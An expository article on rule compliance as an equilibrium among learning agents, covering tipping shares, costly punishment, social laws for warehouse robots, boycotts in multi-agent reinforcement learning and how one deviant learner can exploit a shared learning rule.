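# Rule Compliance as an Equilibrium Among Many Learning Agents

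## When keeping a rule depends on others keeping it

Whether an agent gains by following a rule often depends on how many others follow it. Until September 1967, drivers in Sweden kept left, and anyone who drove on the right alone risked a head-on collision. The Local's *The day Sweden switched to driving on the right* (2017) recounts that at 4.45 on the morning of the 3rd, the few cars still out stopped, crossed over and stopped again, and at five the radio announced that the country now drove on the right. From then on, it was dangerous to keep left. Drivers still wanted to be on the same side as everyone else, but the safe side had changed because the other drivers had switched.

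Here, a rule is a restriction on behaviour that others expect an agent to follow and that the agent is physically able to break. If the agents enforce the rule themselves, it is also a norm. Compliance means following the rule, and defection means breaking it for one's own gain. The agent may be a driver, a boat owner, a robot, a program that fetches web pages or a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, often using tools and messages from other agents. A developer is the person or company that designs, trains or deploys a software agent and can choose whether it complies.

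### Conventions and restraints

Driving on the left and driving on the right were both Nash equilibria in Sweden. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs, and no driver gains by driving on the opposite side from everyone else. Changing sides requires getting everyone to switch at once, but the new rule needs little policing afterward.

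Catch limits are different. If every whaling ship keeps to its quota, the stock recovers, and a ship that ignores the quota then finds more whales to take. The economist Thomas Schelling made this distinction in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a paper on either-or choices. Some improved arrangements are "self-enforcing once arrived at", while others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each party's choice conditional on everybody else's. Research on software agents makes the same distinction. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) separates conventions, where individual and collective interests agree, from essential norms, where they conflict.

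This conflict is called a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with small payoff tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player earns one point more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but the players earn much more when they cooperate.

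It is not always obvious which game people are in. Schelling's paper opens with professional hockey players who didn't wear helmets, one of whom said he went without "because the other guys don't". Some players feared ridicule, which would stop once everyone wore a helmet. If that was the reason, wearing a helmet is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Others believed a helmet made them play worse. If they were right, each player would gain an edge by taking his off, however many others kept theirs on, and players would comply only with a league rule that penalized violations.

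That penalty is a sanction, a loss that other agents or an institution impose on a rule breaker. A sanction can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If a cooperating player fines a defecting partner 2 points, the lone defector earns 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. This assumes for now that fining takes no points from the player who imposes it. Two defectors still earn 1 each, because neither fines the other. Each player therefore does best by matching its partner, as in the Stag Hunt. A catch limit that compliant boats enforce can thus work much like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

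### The tipping share

With many agents the same effect produces a threshold. Suppose that a share x of a large population complies, and that the compliers do the watching. Breaking the rule gains an agent g. The others catch and punish a breaker with probability x·d, where d is the chance of punishment when everyone else complies, and a punished breaker loses L. Whatever good general compliance does for the group falls on breakers and compliers alike, so it drops out of the comparison. Complying pays when

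x·d·L ≥ g, that is, when x ≥ g/(d·L).

The right-hand side is the tipping share, the share of compliant agents above which complying is better than breaking the rule. With g = 2, d = 0.5 and L = 10, it is 2/5, or 40 percent. Two populations with the same rules and penalties can end up at opposite extremes if they start on different sides of this share. If 30 percent comply at first, a breaker gains 2 and expects to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Some compliers then start breaking the rule, which makes punishment rarer and breaking even more attractive. If 50 percent comply at first, the expected loss is 2.5, so breaking the rule brings a net loss of 0.5. Some breakers then start complying, and each one who does makes punishment more likely for the rest.

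How fast they move depends on how agents respond to payoffs. A common assumption is the replicator equation, in which the share of a behaviour grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Set the complier's payoff at zero. The breaker's is then g − x·d·L, the average is (1 − x)(g − x·d·L), and the complier's lead over the average is (1 − x)(x·d·L − g). Multiplying by the share of compliers gives

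dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x·d·L − g).

| Compliant share | Expected loss from breaking | Net gain from breaking | dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.135 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.105 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 |
| 90% | 4.5 | −2.5 | +0.225 |

The population has three equilibria: nobody complies, everybody complies, or exactly 40 percent do. Only the two extremes are stable, meaning the population returns to them after a small disturbance. At 40 percent, any small disturbance grows. A few breakers in a fully compliant population each gain 2 but face an expected loss of nearly 5, so they die out. A few compliers among breakers also die out, because each forgoes the gain of 2 while breakers are almost never caught with so few compliers watching.

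Raising d or L, or lowering g, lowers the threshold. If d·L falls below g, no level of compliance is high enough and only universal defection is stable. If an outside authority punishes breakers with probability d regardless of what the others do, x disappears from the condition, and complying is better either for everybody or for nobody. A tipping share therefore exists only when compliance itself produces the enforcement.

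A temporary rise in g can permanently lower compliance. If g rises from 2 to 6, compliance falls from any starting level, and if it is below 40 percent when g returns to 2, it keeps falling. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) derives the same irreversibility for shared fisheries and forests. When better harvesting technology or a higher market price raises the gain from overuse, restraint collapses, and it does not recover when the gain later falls.

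### Who pays for the punishing

So far, every complier has punished defectors without any effort or risk. Real enforcement takes effort and can invite retaliation, so agents may choose a third option besides complying and defecting, which is to keep the rule but leave the punishing to others. This is called second-order free-riding. Agents who do it benefit from the same orderly fishery as the enforcers but avoid the effort and the risk of retaliation.

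In Sethi and Somanathan's fishery, defectors fish hard, while cooperators and enforcers both hold back. Each enforcer sanctions each defector, which lowers the enforcer's own payoff and takes δ from the defector's. With n users, a defector therefore loses δ·n times the enforcers' share of the population. When nearly everyone complies, restraint is stable only if that share exceeds g/(δ·n), where g is the extra profit from heavy fishing. This threshold has the same form as the tipping share, but only compliers who punish count towards it. Enforcers never earn more than cooperators, and they earn less whenever a defector is present.

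With the numbers above, when half the population punishes and the other half complies without punishing, a would-be breaker expects to lose 2.5. A few breakers still appear, by mistake or experiment, but they soon disappear and compliance returns to almost 100 percent. Punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of the other compliers, so the punishers' share of the population falls slightly each time. After enough such episodes, that share drops below 40 percent and the next breakers multiply, which someone tracking only the compliance rate could not have foreseen.

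Sethi and Somanathan concede in a footnote that a steady trickle of new defectors alone destroys the cooperative outcome. If new enforcers and cooperators also trickle in, the outcome survives for some values of the costs and penalties. A modest supply of new enforcers can therefore offset the erosion, so it matters where they come from. Punishing those who fail to punish might supply them, though this is also costly for whoever does it.

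In other models too, compliance is vulnerable when those who comply do not punish violators. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes in general terms how cooperators who do not punish displace those who do, after which free riders can exploit the group again. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), universal defection is stable for all parameter values, and universal punishing is stable under certain conditions. In the same model, a population that complies without punishing is at a saddle point, where some small changes in the mix of strategies die out and others grow.

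How the cost falls also matters. Fishery enforcers pay per offender, so a defector-free population costs them nothing. A patrol costs money every day. Suppose each punisher in the example pays a standing 0.1 whether or not anyone offends. The punishers' share p then shrinks at the rate 0.1·p(1 − p) with no breaker in sight, and drops from 50 to 40 percent in about four units of time. (On the same clock, compliance in the basic model climbs from 50 to 90 percent in about 1.6.)

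Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested a standing cost of this kind on students in groups of ten. Each student could pay up to 50 cents a round into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. A lone free rider gained 90 cents, 40 more than by contributing in full. Each participant who chose to punish took 10 cents from every low contributor, so four punishers cancelled the extra 40 cents. Each group passed written advice or some of its members on to the next group.

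Punishing was common when it was free. When it cost 1 cent a round, the number of punishers first fell to a low level in all four series of groups and then recovered, averaging between four and five in the later groups of the longer series, which is about the number needed to make free-riding pointless. At 2 cents, the number never exceeded two or three. At 5 cents, it rose for a time in some series and then fell again. A cost of a few cents was enough to push enforcement below its threshold, even though it was small compared with the 40 cents a person could gain by free-riding. However, there were only a few series at each price, and contributions in the 2-cent groups stayed fairly high even with too few punishers to deter anyone. Participants could also exchange messages every round, which may partly explain the results.

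### A moving target

Choosing a best reply is easy when the other agents' behavior is fixed. An agent does best by breaking the rule if 30 percent of the others comply and by keeping it if 50 percent do. Choosing is harder when the others are also learning, because the share that complies changes as everyone adjusts. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) contrasts a lone learner, which only needs to settle on one fixed best strategy, with several agents learning at once, each of which faces an environment that keeps changing. Researchers call this the moving-target problem.

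*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how what one player learns can become outdated as the other player learns. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper. But the first player is learning too and will drift away from rock, so paper will stop being the right choice every time, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. The same problem can affect even a convention. If two people block each other in a corridor and both step to where the other was not, they block each other again, even though each responded correctly to what the other had just done.

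Learners are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in general. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no process of adjustment converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras narrow that result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026). The earlier proof relies on a game with an unusual numerical coincidence in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence, and convergent processes do exist for games without such coincidences. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even a single step of the processes they construct is too hard to compute. After seven decades of attempts, nobody knows a process that is both practical to compute and certain to reach equilibrium in every game.

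Learning settles at an equilibrium more reliably in some classes of game. The basic tipping model is one of them, because it tracks only the share of agents who comply, which can only rise, fall or stay the same. When there are more kinds of behaviour, an equilibrium calculation identifies the states in which compliance would hold, but simulation or observation is needed to find out whether a given set of learners reaches one of them.

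### Four meanings of "learning"

"Learning" covers several processes, and a sanction has to affect the one an agent uses. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents adjust their behaviour at the same time, each by trial and error from its own rewards. Each agent has a policy, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Its learning rule updates this policy from past actions and rewards, here by changing the network's numerical weights. A fine lowers the agent's reward, which makes the fined action less likely. Agents may differ in their learning rules as well as their experience, as when robots from different designers share a warehouse.

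Selection between generations does not require any individual to change. Types that earn more leave more copies, the process the replicator equation describes most directly. The outcome can depend on who meets whom. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a probable loss. When selection by payoff acted within a single group of six, it favoured the model that gave least, and the group succeeded less often. In larger populations with random mixing, at moderate and high risk, selection favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share.

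Often the developer does the learning, noticing that a compliant program is slower or more expensive than a rival's and rewriting it. The developer's gains and losses are then the ones that matter, so a penalty that affects only the program deters no one. Developers also change many agents at once. Suppose the example population is at 50 percent compliance, and one company runs compliant agents that make up 15 percent of the whole. When it switches them all, compliance falls to 35 percent, below the threshold, without a gradual decline that others could notice and resist.

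Finally, a language-model agent can change its behaviour without any change to its weights, by reading what others have done or said. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) showed that training can build this ability. Its agents, trained against a varied set of partners, learned to respond well to a new partner within a single episode. Off-the-shelf models are less dependable. In Huynh and colleagues' experiments, none consistently chose the reply with the highest payoff, even against partners who never changed. For such agents, complying becomes worthwhile at a share of g/(d·L), but they may not start to comply at that share. Anything an agent learns from context lasts only while the text remains there, so a new copy without that text has no information about past punishments.

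## Robots from different designers in one warehouse

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a designer who builds robots to run a warehouse where other designers' robots come to fetch equipment. To keep the robots from getting in each other's way, the designer sets traffic rules for the aisles and requires every robot to put each tool back in its storage place after using it. The warehouse runs smoothly until a new designer, whose bosses want better performance, arrives with a robot that does whatever is best for its own results. This robot leaves tools where it last used them to save the trip back, and other robots then fail at their tasks.

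Keeping right in the aisles is a convention, as on Swedish roads, and needs little enforcement. The rule about putting tools back is different, because a robot that ignores it saves time no matter how many others follow it. It does best when all the others obey, because the tools it needs next are then where they belong.

### Laws that assumed obedience

Researchers call rules like these social laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed them for places where many people program robots separately, such as a planned Stanford building with about a hundred robots. One programmer could not realistically control all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend nearly all their time doing so. A law that everyone knows in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path, prevents many conflicts.

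Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a grid of n by n points, which could be the aisles of a warehouse. Under the simplest law, every robot keeps moving along a single winding loop through all the points. The robots then never collide, even without sensors, but a trip to a nearby point can take on the order of n² steps. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes and gives priority at each junction to the robot that arrives first. This allows much more direct routes. Both laws prevent collisions only if every programmer obeys them, and they assume that every programmer will.

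*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) objects that agents follow social laws only because their designers built them to, and that an agent might do better by breaking the laws while everyone else obeys. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz conceded that the theory had neglected stability and looked for laws that no agent would want to break. The agents in that paper judge each strategy by its worst possible result when the other agent obeys, so a law is stable if no forbidden strategy has a better worst result than the permitted ones. Some games have no stable law, and finding one is computationally intractable in general.

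Researchers still commonly assume that agents obey social laws. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, describe this assumption as basic to the field since Shoham and Tennenholtz's work and call for relaxing it. In Fernandez, Probine and colleagues' *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026), a law can guarantee each agent a certain fraction of what it would earn if the others stayed out of its way, but only if all of them obey. Wu and colleagues propose paying agents to accept restrictions. In their auction, each agent reports what giving up an action would cost it, and payments are set so that no agent gains by lying. An agent in their model that accepts a restriction loses the action altogether, so it cannot take the money and then break the rule, whereas a warehouse robot paid not to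 leave tools on the floor could still leave one there.

### Robots built to punish

Brafman and Tennenholtz model interaction among the robots as a long series of random meetings between two of them. In their main example, each robot either complies or defects, with these payoffs:

| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from complying | 2 | −10 |
| Payoff from defecting | 10 | −5 |

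This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz's stable laws don't help here because the only law that guarantees both robots a payoff of 2 requires both to comply, and a robot that breaks it while the other obeys is guaranteed 10.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's remedy is to turn some of the first designer's robots into punishers, which follow the law with law-abiding robots but defect against any robot they know to have broken it. The designer hard-wires this behaviour and makes it public. If there are enough punishers, a rival designer who works out the payoffs has no reason to build a defector, and the punishers never have to punish.

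Suppose that punishers make up a share q of the robots a known defector meets, and that the rest comply. The defector gets −5 from each punisher and 10 from each of the others, which averages

10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q.

Complying earns 2, so q must be at least 8/15, or about 53 percent, to deter defection. In a warehouse with 16 robots, a defector that faces eight punishers among the other 15 earns exactly as much as a complier. A ninth punisher lowers the defector's average to 1.

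The result has the same form as the tipping share g/(d·L). The gain g from defecting against a complier is 8, the loss L from meeting a punisher instead of a complier is 15, and detection is certain, so d is 1. But only punishers count towards the 8/15, and the designer has fixed their number, so it does not change with the payoffs. This removes the bad equilibrium. A newcomer gains 5 by defecting against an uncontrolled robot that already defects (−5 instead of −10), compared with 8 against a complier. Once the share of punishers exceeds 8/15, a robot therefore does better by complying, whatever the uncontrolled robots do.

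In the paper, the ratio of punishers to ordinary compliers must exceed 8 to 7. The number of what Brafman and Tennenholtz call malicious robots does not affect this threshold, because they assume that two such robots do as well when they meet as they would under the law. In the table, two defectors get −5 each, so the assumption is cautious. The assumption also covers robots from one designer that comply with each other and defect against everyone else.

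For other two-player games, let e be the average payoff under the law, b the average payoff of a defector that meets only law-abiding robots, and w the lowest average to which a punisher can hold it. The paper's general condition then becomes

q > (b − e)/(b − w).

We can find w by treating the meeting as a contest in which the punisher wins whatever the defector loses. The punisher's equilibrium strategy in that contest is the most severe punishment available, which in the table above is to defect. Punishment is possible only in games where w is lower than e. No number of punishers can deter a robot that can secure the lawful payoff by itself, such as one that carries all the tools it needs.

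Harsher punishment needs fewer punishers. If punishers could lock a defector out and hold it to −30, just over 20 percent would be enough.

The choice of law also affects how many punishers are needed. Brafman and Tennenholtz change only the payoff for mutual compliance, from 2 to 0. Two kinds of law then produce the same total payoff. One requires both robots to cooperate. The other lets the robot in one role gain 10 while the other robot gives way and loses 10, which evens out as robots change roles. Under the first law, a defector gains 10 from every law-abiding robot, so by the condition above more than two-thirds of the others must be punishers. Under the second, the favoured robot gains nothing by defecting and the other can only reduce its loss from 10 to 5, so just over one-third is enough.

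All this assumes the first designer has enough robots in the warehouse. If ten more robots join the original 16, the same nine punishers make up only 36 percent of the robots a defector meets, and defecting earns 4.6 on average.

### A boycott by the compliant agents

*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) has all compliant agents boycott defectors instead of relying on special punishers. The agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error to gather apples on a 20-by-20 grid. To preserve the trees, a rule forbids taking more than three apples at a time. In the first experiment, four agents comply and one defector takes up to five at a time.

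A detector monitors the agents and flags any that break the rule. Each compliant agent i then learns to maximize

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − B × (average reward of the flagged agents),

where Rᵢ is its own harvest and B is the boycott ratio. With a single defector and B = 1, every apple the defector picks cancels one that the complier picks. Compliers therefore learn to compete for the apples a defector would take, even if they could gather more elsewhere. The average harvests per episode of 1,000 steps were:

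| Boycott ratio B | Each complier | Defector | Defector's gain from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

The last column compares the defector's harvest with the 984.7 apples that each agent gathered when all five complied. The defector gathered more than this at B = 0.5, but not at B = 1.

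In a second experiment, one agent could gather apples faster than the rest, and the rule required every agent that had recently collected a run of apples to stop valuing more. The fast agent collected 887.2 apples if it complied and 1,110 if it did not. Because it had more to gain from defecting, deterring it took a stronger boycott. It still collected 969 apples at a boycott ratio of 1, and its harvest fell below the compliant level, to 869.6, only at a ratio of 1.5.

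The third experiment looked for equilibria. Of ten agents, eight always complied, and the other two could each comply or defect. Sun and colleagues trained the agents separately for each combination of choices, first without a boycott and then with B = 2:

| Choices of the two agents | Harvest without boycott | Harvest with boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 728.1 each | 728.1 each |
| One complies, one defects | 677.4 for the complier, 935.0 for the defector | 683.1 for the complier, 481.0 for the defector |
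| Both defect | 844.2 each | 677.8 each |

Without the boycott, each agent gathers more by defecting no matter what the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The two agents even gather more when both defect than when both comply, presumably at the expense of the other eight, whose harvests aren't in the matrix. With the boycott, a lone defector gathers 247 fewer apples than it would by complying, and mutual compliance becomes the only equilibrium.

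The boycott is much weaker against two defectors. If one of the two agents already defects, the other gathers 683.1 by complying and 677.8 by defecting. The difference is less than 1 percent, and the published averages have no margin of error. The boycott may weaken partly because its formula averages over the flagged agents, so when two are flagged, an apple that one picks counts only half as much against a complier's reward. With a third defector, defecting might again yield more than complying, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. They assume that at least 80 percent of agents comply from the start and leave open how low that share could go. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate a minimum, though only for their model of random meetings.

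### Mistakes in detection

Punishers and boycotters must know who broke the rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that robots find this out by observing other robots' meetings or receiving reports of them. Sun and colleagues built a detector. For the three-apple limit, it only has to count, and it makes no mistakes. The rule in the second experiment concerns an agent's reward function, which other agents cannot see, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded sequences of rewards, half of them from rule breakers. The network was highly accurate, and more accurate with longer sequences, but they did not measure how detection errors would affect the boycott.

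The warehouse payoffs give a rough idea. Suppose that at each meeting a punisher recognizes a defector with probability d and mistakes a complier for a defector with probability f. A defector that escapes notice gets 10 instead of −5, and a complier that a punisher wrongly punishes gets −10 instead of 2. Defecting then earns 10 − 15qd and complying earns 2 − 12qf, so deterrence requires

q > 8/(15d − 12f).

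If punishers recognize 90 percent of defectors and wrongly punish 10 percent of compliers, the required share of punishers rises from 53 to 65 percent. If they recognize only half of defectors, even a share of 100 percent is not enough.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when detection fails completely. Each agent has a network that learns which actions by others reduce its own reward, and it fines the agents that take those actions according to a fixed formula. The researchers replaced this network with an untrained one in four simulated games. The group's total reward fell from 119.6 to 31.8 in a game about clearing snow, and from 24.6 to almost zero in one about collecting coins.

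### What punishing costs

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, a robot does better by punishing a known defector, because it gets −5 by defecting and would get −10 by complying. Punishers also have to watch the other robots and need more complicated programs, so Brafman and Tennenholtz want as few of them as possible. In other games, the action that hurts a defector most may also hurt the punisher. For example, a robot that blocks an aisle gets no work done while it stands there. Hard-wired punishers are assumed to carry out the threat whatever they lose.

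In the first experiment, boycotting with B = 1 reduced each complier's harvest by 26.5 apples. The four compliers together gave up 106 apples to take 171.6 from the defector. With B = 2, each complier gave up 66.1. A developer might therefore do better by deleting the boycott term from its agent and leaving the boycott to everyone else's, which is second-order free-riding. The payoff matrix does not include this option. Sun and colleagues recognize that the loss could drive agents out of compliance. They compare the boycott ratio to a tax rate, since a higher rate raises more money but also gives more people a reason to evade.

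Tang and colleagues' agents cannot free-ride in this way, because the formula determines when they punish. In one of their games, five agents each choose whether to put 1 into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, a loss of 0.4. If an agent keeps its money, each of the other four fines it, and nobody receives the fines. An agent therefore does better by contributing if each fine exceeds 0.1. It spends the same amount on fining others whether or not it contributes, so that spending doesn't affect the comparison. In simulations, all agents cooperated when the fine was 0.3 or more, even if imposing it cost 1.4. Agents that could choose whether to punish would have had a strong reason to stop.

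Hard-wired punishment can also be wasteful. Tang and colleagues' agents punish less often when defections do not decrease. A version without this adjustment kept punishing opponents that always defected, harming itself without affecting them.

### Deterring an agent that learns

A rival designer can read the punishment policy and calculate in advance that defecting will not benefit their robot. A robot that learns by trial and error may have to break the rule and be punished before it learns this. Brafman and Tennenholtz study this kind of learner in the second half of their paper, where a hard-wired teacher and a learning student repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 13 and the other player gets −13. In one series of experiments, the teacher plays tit-for-tat, repeating the student's previous move, so it punishes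 a defection one round later.

Whether this works depends on the student's learning rule. One student remembers the previous round and values a reward in the next round at 90 percent of the same reward now. Suppose it is still trying both moves equally often. If it cooperates, it gets 10 or −13 in this round, an average of −1.5. The teacher will cooperate in the next round, which is worth 11.5 on average. If the student defects, it averages 3.5 now and −9.5 in the next round. Over the two rounds,

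cooperating is worth −1.5 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 8.85,

defecting is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 9.5 = −5.05.

This student learned to cooperate almost all the time, as long as it kept experimenting enough. A simpler student records only the immediate payoff of each move, so it compares −1.5 with 3.5 and prefers to defect. Tit-for-tat had disappointing results with the simpler student.

Each experiment pairs one teacher with one student, and most do not account for losses from teaching. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each agent remains either a complier or a defector throughout its training. A developer could use their payoff matrices to decide which kind to build, but no agent in the experiments learns to stop defecting.

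People who had not heard about a punishment policy also had to experience it. In Cooper, Lee and colleagues' *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), participants drove a simulated car over a one-lane bridge 20 times, with a self-driving car coming the other way. Faster crossings earned more, up to 13 cents a round. If participants pushed in out of turn, the self-driving car backed off and, for one group, punished them in the next round by taking the bridge first and crossing slowly. The researchers had computed this response to hold the driver's pay to 2 cents with the least loss to the car itself.

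About 85 percent of participants pushed in at least once, whether or not the car would retaliate. Of the 31 who did so in the group that faced retaliation, 14 never pushed in again after the first punishment, while 17 did. In the other group, all 16 who pushed in did so again. The retaliating car also sounded its horn, which may account for part of the effect.

Learners deterred by punishment do not necessarily learn to punish others. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The rule was to keep prices high, as in a cartel, so customers would be better off if a seller broke it. One scripted rival played tit-for-tat by copying the model's last price. Models trained against it learned to keep their prices high in all three runs when training gave weight to later profits. Without that weight,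 they undercut the rival, much as Brafman and Tennenholtz's simpler student defected.

The researchers then paired each deterred model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10 percent. The other did not respond, and the cut was profitable. The scripted rival had never cut its price first, so the models had had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. If warehouse robots learned the same way, they would comply while the first designer's punishers were around, but a newcomer could exploit them once the punishers were gone.

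## A group in which one agent learns differently

In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so a setting that suits one turbine can reduce the output of the whole farm. Engineers lack models accurate enough to calculate the best settings in advance, but they can let the turbines search by trial and error, each using only the record of its own settings and output. Mathematicians have proved that certain learning rules lead to the highest total output, provided every turbine uses the same rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask what happens when one turbine uses a different rule.

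In this setting, the rule that agents are expected to follow is the learning rule itself, so an agent that learns differently is a deviant. It may be a turbine with a fault, or one whose owner wants more from it than the shared learning rule delivers.

### Settling on the highest total

Shah and Marden test a learning rule that Marden, Young and Pao published in 2014. Each agent keeps a baseline action and the payoff it brought, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent is also in one of two states, labelled content and discontent. A content agent repeats its baseline action but, with a very small probability ε^c, tries a different one. A discontent agent picks its actions at random.

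As long as a content agent repeats its action and gets the same payoff, nothing changes. After any other round, the agent takes the latest action and payoff u as its new baseline. It becomes content with probability

ε^(b(1 − u))

and discontent otherwise. The constants are the same for everyone: ε is small, c is at least the number of agents, and b is at most 1. With ε = 0.01 and b = 1, an agent settles for a payoff of 0.8 about 40 percent of the time, for 0.5 in 10 percent of cases and for 0 in 1 percent.

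Shah and Marden's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents get 0.5 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. If both follow the learning rule, they end up cooperating, although each would gain by defecting and neither can observe the other.

This works because two discontent agents settle on a pair of actions only if both become content. The probability of that is

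ε^(b(1 − u₁)) × ε^(b(1 − u₂)) = ε^(b(2 − (u₁ + u₂))),

which depends only on the total payoff. With the numbers above, it is 1 percent for mutual cooperation, 0.4 percent when one agent defects and 0.06 percent for mutual defection. Once settled, the agents stay put until one of them experiments, which is about equally rare everywhere. As ε approaches zero, they therefore spend almost all their time cooperating.

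With any number of agents, the group settles on the highest total payoff in every interdependent game, one where every subset of the agents can affect the payoff of someone outside it. This is guaranteed only in the long run, and it can take many rounds because content agents rarely experiment. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, a content agent experiments once in 10,000 rounds.

### What one deviant does to the group

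A deviant that acts at random keeps changing the other agent's payoff, so the other agent never stays content for long. In the limit, all four combinations of actions occur equally often, and each agent's average payoff is 0.375. Because the deviant loses too, its random behavior looks more like a fault than a strategy.

If the deviant never changes its action, the other agent is in effect learning alone. Against a deviant that always cooperates, the other agent gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so it settles on defection and the deviant gets 0. Against one that always defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting, so it defects as well. The deviant then gets 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would get from mutual cooperation, and this loss deters constant defection even though nobody designed it as a punishment.

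A developer can do better by keeping the learning rule and changing one number. Suppose that b is 1/2 for the other agent and the deviant sets its own b to 1. The deviant now settles less readily. At a payoff of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it becomes content 10 percent of the time instead of 32 percent. The probability that both agents settle becomes

ε^((1 − u₁) + ½(1 − u₂)),

where u₁ is the deviant's payoff. This is highest where 2u₁ + u₂ is highest, so the pair now maximizes a total that counts the deviant twice:

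| Outcome | Deviant's payoff | Other's payoff | Plain total | Total with deviant counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Only the deviant defects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Only the other defects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The pair settles on the outcome in which the deviant defects and the other cooperates. In a larger group, the deviant's payoff counts b′/b times as much as anyone else's, where b′ is the deviant's constant and b is everyone else's. In this game, any weight above 5/3 is enough to produce the deviant's favored outcome. How often the deviant experiments does not affect the outcome. Neither constant can exceed 1, so a deviant cannot gain extra weight in a group that already uses 1.

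To get around that limit, Shah and Marden give the deviant a different learning rule. The deviant never experiments while content, but it sometimes gives up its payoff spontaneously, often if the payoff is low and rarely if it is the highest the deviant can get. With their settings and ε = 0.01, it gives up a payoff of 0.5 in a third of all rounds and a payoff of 0.8 in about one round in 840. Each time, it starts acting at random, which disturbs the other agent's payoff and restarts the search. Cooperation never lasts, and in the long run the deviant gets 0.8 and the other agent gets 0. The same method gets the deviant its highest possible payoff in every interdependent game. To tune the rule, a developer needs to know that payoff and the smallest gap between the deviant's possible payoffs.

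### Two impossibility results

Shah and Marden prove that no learning rule that uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs (a "completely uncoupled" rule) protects the group against a faulty agent in every interdependent game. If one agent acts at random, or always repeats an action that belongs to the best combination, the others cannot always reach the highest total payoff. If one agent is stuck on any action at all, the others cannot always reach the highest total payoff among themselves.

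The random case is simple, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a random agent defects half the time whatever the other does. For a stuck agent, the proof compares two games with three agents and two actions, A and B. The third agent is stuck on B, and the first then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever the second does. In one game, the second agent gets 0.9 if it plays B while the first plays A, so the highest total requires the first agent to play A. In the other game, that 0.9 is 0, so the first agent should play B. The first agent's own payoffs are the same in both games, so no completely uncoupled rule can lead it to A in one and B in the other.

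The second theorem shows that an agent can have an incentive to deviate. Suppose a completely uncoupled rule always leads to the highest total payoff when everyone follows it. Then in some interdependent game, an agent gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule.

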